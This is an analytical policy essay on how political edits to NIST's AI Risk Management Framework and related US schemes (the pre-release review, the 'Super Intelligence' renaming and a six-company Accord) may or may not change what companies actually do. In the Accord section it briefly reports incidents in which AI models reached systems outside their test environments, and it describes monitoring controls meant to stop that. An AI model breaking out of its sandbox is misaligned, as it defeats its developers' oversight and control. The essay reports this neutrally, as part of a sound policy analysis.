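# Do voluntary AI risk frameworks shape company practice after political sponsors rewrite them?

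## What voluntary AI risk frameworks are and how a company adopts one

A voluntary AI risk framework describes how an organisation can look for, test for and reduce the harms its AI systems may cause. No law requires the organisation to follow it. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have all written such frameworks. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. Since 2025 the US government has ordered changes to it for policy reasons, and it is unclear whether companies will change their practices in response.

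Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a statistical model. Its staff read in the AI RMF that an organisation should evaluate its systems for bias, so they start comparing the model's approval rates across groups of applicants every quarter. In July 2025, the White House orders NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Would the lender keep testing, given that nobody has told it to stop?

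Real cases are harder to interpret than this one. NIST (2023) later added a notice to the online text listing the subjects to be removed as misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The list does not name bias testing, and NIST had published no revision by September 2026, so it is unclear how much of the fairness material will be removed. Lending law has also changed. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer credit, gave up disparate-impact analysis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This analysis uses statistics to look for practices that disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, although Consumer Reports, which opposed it, points out that disparate-impact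 liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and various state laws. A lender that dropped its bias test that autumn might have been reacting to NIST, to the Bureau, or to the cost of the test.

### What NIST wrote

Congress directed NIST to produce the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST developed it with companies and public bodies over 18 months. The agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). This gave organisations that would later use the framework a chance to shape it. NIST called the framework a living document, numbered its versions like software, and expected to review it with formal input from the AI community by 2028, but the White House order was not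 part of that plan.

The AI RMF is a management standard, a document that sets out which processes an organisation should run (policies, roles, tests, reviews) without requiring a particular result. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. A lender could therefore measure a wide gap in approval rates, decide to accept it, record the decision and still be following the framework. The law may still forbid the gap, and the framework includes keeping track of the law among its listed tasks.

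The first half of the document describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, the last of which is "fair with harmful bias managed". The second half, the Core, has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the company does | Subcategories | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and accountability | 19 | Names who answers for the credit model |
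| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the people it may affect | 18 | Records that a refusal may fall unevenly on some groups |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the risks it has mapped | 22 | Compares outcomes across groups |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the results | 13 | Retrains the model, withdraws it or accepts the risk |

NIST supplements the framework with a Playbook and profiles. The Playbook is an online companion that suggests actions for each subcategory, while a profile applies the Core to a particular setting or technology. The most important profile so far is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which covers systems that produce content such as text and images. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts twelve risk areas in it and more than two hundred suggested actions, each tied to one of the four functions. The risk areas range from confident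 falsehoods and harmful bias to help with chemical or biological weapons. NIST has continued to add profiles while revising the framework itself. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it announces a concept note, dated April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure.

### Measure 2.11, from text to task

The lender's test is based on Measure 2.11, a one-line subcategory in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Under it, the company is to evaluate the fairness and bias problems it found under Map and document the results. The line doesn't specify an evaluator, method, threshold or date, so the company has to choose them.

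A company can begin by writing what NIST calls profiles. The lender describes how it manages AI risk today in a Current Profile and how it would like to manage it in a Target Profile, then draws up an action plan to close the gaps. If the target includes Measure 2.11 and the lender has never tested for bias, the plan will include a bias test. But this happens only if the lender has mapped bias as a risk, under the subcategories that cover a system's likely effects on people. Even then, Measure 1.1 allows a company to document a risk that it will not or cannot measure. The lender could therefore drop the test, document that the risk is unmeasured, and still follow version 1.0.

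Under Govern 2.1 the company documents who is responsible for mapping, measuring and managing risks, and under Govern 2.3 its executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. Regular assessments should also involve outside assessors or internal experts who did not build the system (Measure 1.3). At the lender, a model-risk team separate from the developers might assess the system, and a named executive might sign off the result.

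For the test itself the Playbook is much more detailed than the Core. NIST suggests that the company identify the types of harm and the groups that might suffer them, put numbers on the harm, and look for inputs that may stand in for membership of a group, with credit score and ZIP code as its examples. Two of the metrics it lists are enough to show how much the company still has to decide. For two groups of applicants, A and B:

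- statistical parity difference = P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)
- equal opportunity difference = P(approved | would repay, A) − P(approved | would repay, B)

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 800 in A and 600 in B would repay a loan. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It then approves 760 applicants from A and 620 from B, which is a gap of 14 percentage points by the first metric. The second metric shows no gap, though in practice it relies partly on an estimate, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. NIST lists both metrics and leaves the choice to the company.

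NIST also suggests that the company define in advance what difference it will accept and what it will do if the difference exceeds that limit. Under Manage, the company then uses the result to decide whether the system should go ahead and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. The Playbook offers questions to answer in writing, such as how the company has mitigated bias in its data and how often it should repeat the check.

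The lender's final instruction might require the model-risk team to compute the approval gap on recent applications every quarter, compare it with a limit of five points, and file a report. If the gap exceeds the limit, the head of credit has thirty days to decide on a remedy. Almost none of this comes from NIST. Once the instruction is in the procedure manual and in someone's job description, a change to the AI RMF does not alter it unless someone at the lender rewrites it. But the team may have won its budget by citing the framework, and that argument weakens if the line it cited is removed.

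A company can get help with the translation. In February 2026 the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, and the US Treasury released a version of the AI RMF for finance. It adds 230 control objectives to NIST's subcategories, usually three to five for each, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). A firm that barely uses AI starts with 21 objectives, and the number rises to all 230 for a firm that has built AI into its whole business. For each objective, a reference guide offers five example controls and four examples of evidence. The financial version is more detailed than NIST's. Under NIST's Measure 2.10, on privacy, a company examines and documents privacy risk. In the financial version, the firm conducts an initial examination of privacy risks, sets up mechanisms for incidents such as data breaches,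 and establishes procedures for tracking customers' consent, according to Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). Many of the controls assign an owner and call for evidence that should withstand an audit, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

Copies like this one complicate any edit to the original framework, because NIST cannot delete text from other organizations' documents. KPMG lists fairness among the topics of the control objectives, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the financial version as support for the AI Action Plan, the same White House plan that contained the order to NIST. Private catalogues contain similar material. Secure Controls Framework's *AI TEVV Fairness & Bias Assessment* (2026), one entry in a collection of 1,534 controls, calls for mechanisms to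 examine the fairness and bias of AI systems before deployment.

### Certificates, company policies and the missing referee

ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management standard, but a company can obtain a certificate for it. Two international standards bodies published it in December 2023, and no single government can rewrite it. It contains 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited outside body checks the company's management system, and the certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year in between, as Dhiman describes. The audit covers the company's processes, not the merits of any one model, so a certified lender may still produce biased credit scores.

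The companies that train the most capable general models have written another kind of framework for themselves. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Typically the company names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, describes how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. The company both writes and uses the policy, and can amend it when it likes.

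Nobody certifies compliance with the AI RMF or enforces it directly. A company can keep using version 1.0 after NIST has replaced it. It can also say that it follows the framework without offering proof, and the claim would be hard to disprove because NIST lets users select the subcategories that suit them and sets no minimum. Dhiman calls the resulting evidence "self-attested alignment". KPMG, which sells help with this work, reports that many organisations believe they are in line with NIST's principles, but that gaps appear when they apply those principles to large language models. NIST wrote that using the framework "alone will not lead to" the changes in roles, culture and incentives that risk management needs, and it left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work.

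### Adoption in substance and on paper

A sponsor is the government or body that gives a framework its authority and can rewrite or withdraw it. For the AI RMF, this is the US government, acting through NIST. A political edit is a change that a sponsor orders for policy reasons, whether it deletes, renames or adds something. The July 2025 order is an example, but correcting a faulty formula would not count. Safety content means the parts of a framework that a company uses to find, test for or reduce a harm. The term deliberately covers harm from bias and false information as well as from misuse and loss of control, so it includes Measure 2.11.

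Adoption is substantive when it changes what staff do and what managers decide. For example, the lender might find a gap and hold back a new model until the developers have fixed it. Adoption is ceremonial when it produces documents, titles or claims but leaves the work unchanged. For example, a lender might appoint a head of responsible AI and put NIST's name on its website, but launch the same model on the same day as it would have without the framework.

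Sociologists of organisations, beginning with John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977, call this kind of gap decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, daily work doesn't follow the formal policy. For example, the manual requires a quarterly bias test but nobody runs it. In means–ends decoupling, staff do the required work but it doesn't achieve its purpose. They might run the test every quarter using a metric that cannot detect the disadvantage applicants suffer. Asking for the test reports would expose policy–practice decoupling but do little about means–ends decoupling, because the reports would all exist.

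The effect of an edit depends on these distinctions. Persistence is the continuation of a practice after the rule or sponsor that prompted it has changed or gone, and it helps loan applicants only if the lender actually followed the practice. If the lender never ran the bias test, deleting Measure 2.11 does not harm applicants, and they don't benefit if the lender still claims to have adopted the framework. The lender may also have tested for bias before it ever opened the AI RMF, and adopted the framework because it was easy to do so. That would be a selection effect, a difference between adopters and other companies that existed before adoption and that an observer can mistake for its result. A test that began before the lender adopted the framework may well continue after the framework is changed or withdrawn.

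### Deployers and frontier developers

The lender is a deployer, a company that uses an AI system in its business. It counts as one here even if its own staff built the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. NIST notes that a developer often does not know how customers will use its system. A deployer may also not recognise that its use creates risks the developer never considered.

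Deployers are numerous and mostly do this work privately, so outsiders learn about them largely from surveys, interviews and occasional checks of compliance with a specific law. The few frontier developers publish policies and test results that outsiders can read and score. The edits also affect the two groups differently. Deployers deal daily with fairness in lending, hiring or insurance, a subject close to the language that the White House wants removed. Frontier developers' policies deal mainly with misuse and loss of control, which the 2025 order did not ask NIST to delete. If frontier developers kept their safety tests after July 2025, we could therefore infer little about whether the lender kept its own.

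## What political sponsors have changed in the frameworks since 2025

Between January 2025 and September 2026, the White House ordered deletions from the AI RMF, but the US government published no change to its text. Officials renamed the bodies that test AI and later renamed the technology itself, and the president added two voluntary schemes for frontier developers. The table sorts these changes by kind and includes one from Britain for comparison.

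| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 executive order on AI | Deletion |
| February 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Renaming |
| March 2025 | "AI safety" and "AI fairness" leave the terms for NIST's research partners | Deletion, with some additions |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Renaming |
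| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan orders three subjects out of the AI RMF | Deletion, ordered but not yet published |
| May 2026 | The institute's research consortium gets a new name | Renaming |
| June 2026 | An executive order sets up voluntary review of frontier models before release | Addition |
| 29 September 2026 | Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" | Renaming |
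| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord | Addition |

### Orders to delete and rename in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also addressed privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption, according to *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

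Both the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile remained in place after Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The AI RMF rests on an act of Congress, which a president cannot revoke. The profile had a weaker basis, since the 2023 order had instructed NIST to write it, but NIST did not withdraw it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an order Trump also signed that month, which told senior officials to end the previous administration's measures for regulating advanced models.

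In March the changes reached NIST's research partners. The US AI Safety Institute, a NIST unit that tested advanced models, worked with a consortium of companies and universities under a standard research agreement. Wired magazine reported that a new version of this agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. It also dropped an interest in labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin. The new version added a request that members give priority to reducing "ideological bias" and strengthening America's position in AI. The agreement concerned joint research, so a lender outside the consortium would not have noticed the change.

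In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept a testing role, but with a narrower list of harms. Lutnick asked it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also gave it the new task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The consortium kept its old name until May 2026. NIST has continued to publish draft guidance under the centre's new name on handling incidents and evaluating models, including a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests for language models.

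Britain had made a similar move four months earlier. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said that its work would not change, but the government also announced that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government narrowed the list of harms mainly by telling its own institute what to work on, and did not order anyone to delete passages from a published framework.

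In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the US government ordered the deletion of references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the AI RMF. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes the plan as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector.

### What NIST would have to delete

In August 2026, the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still read "A revised version is in progress." NIST's pages offered only version 1.0 of the AI RMF through the end of September 2026, although several consultancy pages describe a version 1.1 as if it existed. Any estimate of what the order will remove therefore has to start from version 1.0.

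A word search of the Executive Summary and the Core finds surprisingly few matches, as the table below shows. The first three rows are the subjects named in the order, and the others are related words.

| Search term | Executive Summary | Core | Where in the Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| misinformation | 0 | 0 | |
| climate change | 0 | 0 | |
| diversity, equity, inclusion (as a phrase) | 0 | 1 | Govern 3 |
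| diverse, diversity | 0 | 8 | Govern 3 and 3.1, Map 1.2, introductory text |
| equitable, inequitable | 3 | 0 | |
| bias, biases | 1 | 2 | Measure 2.11, and a remark on reviewers' own biases |
| sustainability | 2 | 1 | Measure 2.12 |

If NIST reads the order literally, it has to rewrite one heading in the Core, Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in the management of AI risk. The edit would be awkward because one of the two subcategories under that heading, Govern 3.2, is unrelated to those processes. It covers who does what when people and AI systems work together, so NIST would need to give it a new heading or move it under an existing one.

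A broader reading would take in passages that deal with the same subjects in other words. Four subcategories are then at risk:

- Govern 3.1, under which a diverse team informs decisions about risk. NIST counts disciplines, experience and expertise as diversity here, as well as demographics.
- Map 1.2, under which the people who describe a system's setting reflect "demographic diversity" and a broad range of expertise.
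- Measure 2.11, the evaluation of fairness and bias.
- Measure 2.12, the assessment of the environmental impact of training and running models.

Of these four, Measure 2.11 matters most to a loan applicant because it is the only one under which a lender would check how its model treats applicants. Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 concern the make-up of the team, and a lender could drop both without changing any of its tests. Measure 2.12 concerns energy use and other environmental impacts. Measure 2.11 contains neither "diversity" nor "equity", so whether the order removes much safety content from the Core depends largely on whether NIST counts fairness testing as a reference to DEI.

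The other 68 subcategories would remain even on the broad reading, though NIST might trim some phrases, such as "the planet" in Map 1.1. Several could support a bias test. NIST asks organisations to understand their legal duties (Govern 1.1), to estimate the likelihood and size of a system's effects (Map 5.1), and to check whether their controls work, including through reports of effects on affected communities (Measure 1.2). A lender that wanted to keep its quarterly comparison could cite all three. But it would lose the one line that names bias, and perhaps the Playbook's suggestions on metrics and proxies attached to that line.

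The Generative AI Profile has more text on the subjects in the order. Information integrity, harmful bias and homogenisation, and environmental impacts, three of its twelve risk areas, are close to those subjects. The information integrity area directly covers large-scale campaigns of false information. The order names the framework but not the profile, so NIST could leave the profile alone. If NIST cut those three areas, the other nine would remain, including help with chemical or biological weapons, privacy, information security, and confabulation, NIST's term for falsehoods that a model confidently produces by mistake. A company could still use the profile to test whether its chatbot invents facts, but it might no longer find advice on people using the chatbot to spread falsehoods deliberately.

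### Reasons for and against the deletions

The administration placed its order in the part of the Action Plan about free speech. It argued that the government should not interfere with lawful expression through AI, and that systems bought by federal agencies should reflect the truth and not a social agenda. The underlying concern is that companies may treat a federal agency's advice on misinformation as an instruction to filter speech that officials dislike, because even a voluntary framework can end up in contracts and regulators' questions. The plan also aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). On this view, any subject in a framework burdens American developers unless it helps a system work better.

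Parts of this argument are fairly strong. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, especially while events are still unfolding, and a standards agency has no special skill in settling those disputes. Someone could also favour diverse teams and still think that a technical framework should cover only how AI systems behave, not who builds them.

Critics reply that the harms do not depend on the vocabulary. It is possible to calculate whether a model refuses creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another, and a lender whose model does so loses good customers. A researcher who worked with the institute told Wired that neglecting such problems could let systems that discriminate by income or demographic group go unchecked. NIST gave a practical reason for diverse teams in the Core itself, saying that they have more chances to "surface problems and identify existing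 and emergent risks". Because the order names subjects rather than passages, cautious officials may also cut more than the White House wants, and cautious companies may drop tests that no one asked them to drop.

The two sides disagree most sharply about misinformation, because one regards as censorship what the other considers a safety measure. They may disagree less about bias testing. The administration says it wants accurate systems without ideological bias, and comparing error rates across groups is one way to check accuracy. But the choice of metric matters. The lender's model showed a gap in overall approval rates but none among applicants who would repay, and an official who objects to equalising outcomes could reject the first comparison and accept the second. NIST could therefore keep a narrower version of the test in Measure 2.11 by asking for equal accuracy without mentioning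 equal approval rates.

Both arguments also assume that companies act on what NIST writes, the administration's about speech no less than the critics' about bias.

### Review before release

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, moved in the other direction by adding a voluntary pre-release review of what it calls covered frontier models, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, and new instructions on defending federal networks, according to PPC Land. The government asked for about a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump signed the order without a public ceremony, less than two weeks after postponing one because of concerns about a similar policy, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed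 another one* (2026).

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and adds that advanced AI raises new national security considerations which agencies must handle together. Klare reads the order, together with a national security memorandum issued four days later, as a turn to a more cautious and "custodial" stance. PPC Land goes further and somewhat overstates the case by describing a full circle completed in 17 months. Biden's order obliged developers to report their tests, while Trump's asks them for access. Biden's order also covered discrimination and jobs, which the published accounts of the new review do not mention.

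Talks with companies about release standards followed, but the resulting framework was not made public. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), they welcomed the aim of safe innovation but objected to a confidential process that gives the government early access to frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was more critical, arguing that the president had taken control of releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without clear authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy.

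Some of this is reasonable to keep confidential. A test for help with biological weapons can itself contain dangerous information, and companies will not hand over unreleased models if competitors might learn about them. These are stronger reasons to withhold test questions and results than to withhold the rules. The secrecy also makes the scheme hard to use as evidence. Outsiders can at least compare a company's practice with the text of the AI RMF, but they have no text for this scheme. If a developer delays a model, they cannot tell whether it is following the framework, negotiating over it or behind schedule.

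This scheme is also less voluntary than the AI RMF. The government buys frontier developers' products and can restrict their exports, while a lender that ignores NIST faces no comparable risk from NIST. If frontier developers follow the June framework closely, that may reflect the government's bargaining power and be weak evidence of how much a voluntary document influences companies.

### From "Artificial" to "Super" Intelligence

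According to Hendrix, Trump has disliked the word "artificial" since at least the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025. Hendrix traces the change in terminology from a remark in a speech to an online poll and then to an address at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" and under which the branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

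The order changes language much more than law. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that it defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and leaves existing regulations, contracts and historical documents unchanged. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for a new definition and for possible changes to existing statutes.

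*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the statute as covering machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. The lender's credit model predicts whether people will repay, so it now counts as Super Intelligence in federal documents. AI developers usually reserve that term for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. NIST's definition of an AI system is very close to the statute's, so the new name doesn't change what the AI RMF covers.

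The administration changed the name because, according to the order, today's systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and the government's terminology should reflect "the limitless opportunities they create". Trump has also called the new term more accurate. Critics object mainly on practical grounds. Dickey warns that companies will have to manage two vocabularies, one in federal material and the other in statutes, contracts, internal policies and supplier questionnaires. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California, said that Congress would do the same except when it means a frontier language model near or at the level of superintelligence. Lieu's exception points to a drawback of the new name. If a regulator's rules on "SI" apply to credit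 scoring, the term can no longer single out the systems that worry people most.

NIST complied with the order within a day. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, describes its "super intelligence efforts" in testing, guidelines and standards. Directly below the new title, the page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under that name. Giella also found both the old and new terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. The order covers reports and policy documents, so a revised framework would presumably have to use the new term. Every contract or control catalogue that cites the "AI RMF" would then be using an outdated title.

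Some companies also followed the order, though it did not apply to them. Hendrix reports that Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the term in an earnings call, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended it in an interview. Trump had meanwhile called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, according to Giella. These are among the few direct observations of companies reacting to one of the edits, and they show that a sponsor can change corporate vocabulary within weeks. However, a company can easily change its wording without adding or dropping any test, and firms of this size have an obvious reason to please the president.

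### The Accord and the promises of 2023

Trump signed the Accord on the same day as the renaming order, together with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text fills about a page. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises as follows:

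1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
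3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This is close to how banks organise risk management, where one group runs the controls, others check them, and the board oversees the whole. The Accord is also largely a management standard, since most of it concerns who oversees whom. The passage on hacking is an exception because it specifies an outcome, and it came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. The Accord goes further than NIST's AI RMF on outside checks, because it calls for both an internal team and an external auditor, while NIST accepts either.

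The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The signatories accept that laws may eventually codify the measures, but the Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Mascellino and Basu, 2026) mentions no deadline, no penalty, no level of risk at which a company must stop, no duty to publish the auditors' findings, and no test for who counts as independent. A developer could meet the third layer with a thorough audit of its most capable model or a short review of its paperwork, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

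For comparison, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. More companies, including Nvidia, signed up that September. The companies said the commitments would apply to generative models more powerful than those already released, and would last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments | The Accord, as reported |
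|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | Internal monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | External red-teamers, and rewards or other incentives for people who report weaknesses | External auditor or evaluator of the company's controls |
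| Board oversight | No specific commitment | Independent committee |
| Publication | Public reports on capabilities, limits and risks, including effects on fairness and bias | No commitment |
| Bias and privacy | Priority for research on both | No commitment |
| AI-made audio and images | Watermarks or other ways to identify them | No commitment |
| Theft of unreleased models | Investment in security | No specific commitment |
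| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings among the companies |

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on internal organisation, since no company promised a board committee or an audit of its controls in 2023. It is weaker on all measures that would let the public check on a company, and on all harms other than misuse and loss of control. The 2023 commitments touched on all three subjects of the deletion order, with research on bias, labels for AI-made content, and a promise to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change. None of these appears in the accounts of the Accord. A later sponsor wrote a new document with a different list rather than deleting the old commitments, which the Biden White House had negotiated and the companies had published.

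Supporters see the Accord as the right division of labour. The vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. This view has some merit. The developers know their models best, a page of principles can take effect the day it is signed, and a statute written in 2026 might fit the models of 2028 badly. Signing in public also gives journalists, shareholders and employees a promise they can cite if a company breaks it.

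Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it is inadequate to leave companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which signed the Accord, partly agrees. He told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. The vague text will have been a reasonable first step if the regular meetings produce detailed standards and Congress later adopts them. Otherwise, each company will continue to define the controls against which its own auditor judges it.

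## Theories of why practice follows, ignores or outlives a written standard

Whether a political edit changes a company's daily work depends largely on why the company adopted the framework. Sociologists and economists have offered four main explanations for why organisations adopt standards. Organisations may want to look legitimate; they may have a problem to solve or, later on, follow what others are doing; their own specialists may have built routines around the standard; or they may want to reassure buyers. Most of this research is about how practices spread, and none of it covers an AI framework rewritten by its own sponsor, so applying it to such an edit is an inference.

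### Adoption for the sake of legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, concluded that organisations often adopt formal departments, policies and programmes because the law, the professions and public opinion treat them as the proper way to run things. The usual explanation had been that complicated work needs formal coordination, but researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers did not carry out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. An organisation with these formal structures gains trust, money and protection from charges of negligence, whether or not its work improves. Two of Meyer and Rowan's examples are the No Smoking sign, which gives this protection even if nobody enforces it, and the economic analysis that reassures investors even though nobody reads or believes it.

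Such structures often fit the work badly, because general rules don't suit every case and different outsiders make incompatible demands. Close inspection would only expose the misfit. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations cope by decoupling the formal structure from the work. Managers keep the structure, leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little information about results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore their cure rates. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate because they also find it easier to accept credentials than to check them. Meyer and Rowan think staff mostly act in good faith and sort out practical problems informally.

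If a lender had adopted the AI RMF in this way, an edit would change only its documents. Once NIST deleted Measure 2.11, the lender would cut the matching paragraph from its policy and go on using its credit model as before. A renaming would probably spread fastest. Meyer and Rowan compare the labels on an organisation chart to the motives people give for their own behaviour, and argue that the right label can turn an activity into a valued service. Some technology executives took up "Super Intelligence" quickly, which fits this argument well. An addition such as the Accord would produce new committees and titles, but the same people would go on making the same decisions.

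However, the federal government is only one source of legitimacy. Courts, insurers and professional bodies also help define what a prudent lender does. If they still expect a bias test, the lender has a reason to keep the paragraph that NIST removed.

Meyer and Rowan also expect less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the output. They place organisations on a range from producers whose customers can inspect the product to schools, whose results are hard to assess. A lender's work falls at both ends of this range. It learns within a few years how many borrowers defaulted, so it probably watches its default forecasts closely. But it has no such record for the people it refused, so it can much more easily neglect the fairness test.

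Companies under the same pressure also decouple practice from policy in different ways. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Where local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the response was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without a plan. After an edit to the framework, a bank with uncoordinated units might drop its bias test for car loans and keep it for credit cards without headquarters deciding on either.

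### Need first, convention later

The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) argued that the reason for adopting a practice changes as it spreads. They studied how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935, which required them to hire staff on merit rather than political connections. Before about 1915, cities seem to have adopted the rules to solve particular administrative problems. Later, cities adopted them because they had become the accepted way to run a city, and a city's own characteristics no longer strongly predicted whether it would adopt them.

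Under this account, the effect of an edit to the AI RMF depends on when and why a company adopted the practice. Suppose one lender started testing for bias in 2019, after finding a costly flaw in its model. It would probably keep testing, because its reason for doing so doesn't depend on what NIST writes. Another lender that adopted the framework in 2025 only because its competitors had may stop once it sees them stopping.

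I would not assume that late adopters always give up first, though.

A practice that everyone takes for granted can be very stable because nobody asks what it is for, while an early adopter may drop a practice once it has solved the problem that led it to adopt it. American cities rarely abolished civil service rules after adopting them, whatever their original reasons, but those rules had decades to become normal. The AI RMF is much younger, and in many industries it may not yet be established enough to last by convention alone.

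*Civil Service Adoption in America*, a later study of more than 1,000 municipal governments, found that city employees were also an important force behind the adoption of civil service rules. They stood to benefit from the rules and pushed for them where they had enough influence. Some of what looks like cities imitating each other may therefore have been a response to pressure from their own employees.

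### Specialists who turn vague rules into routines

The sociologists Lauren Edelman and Frank Dobbin give such insiders a central role in explaining how American employers responded to civil rights law. According to the summary of Edelman's 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so organisations had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Personnel managers and lawyers responded by creating offices, procedures and written policies. Courts came to accept many of these as signs of compliance, which gave other employers a reason to copy them.

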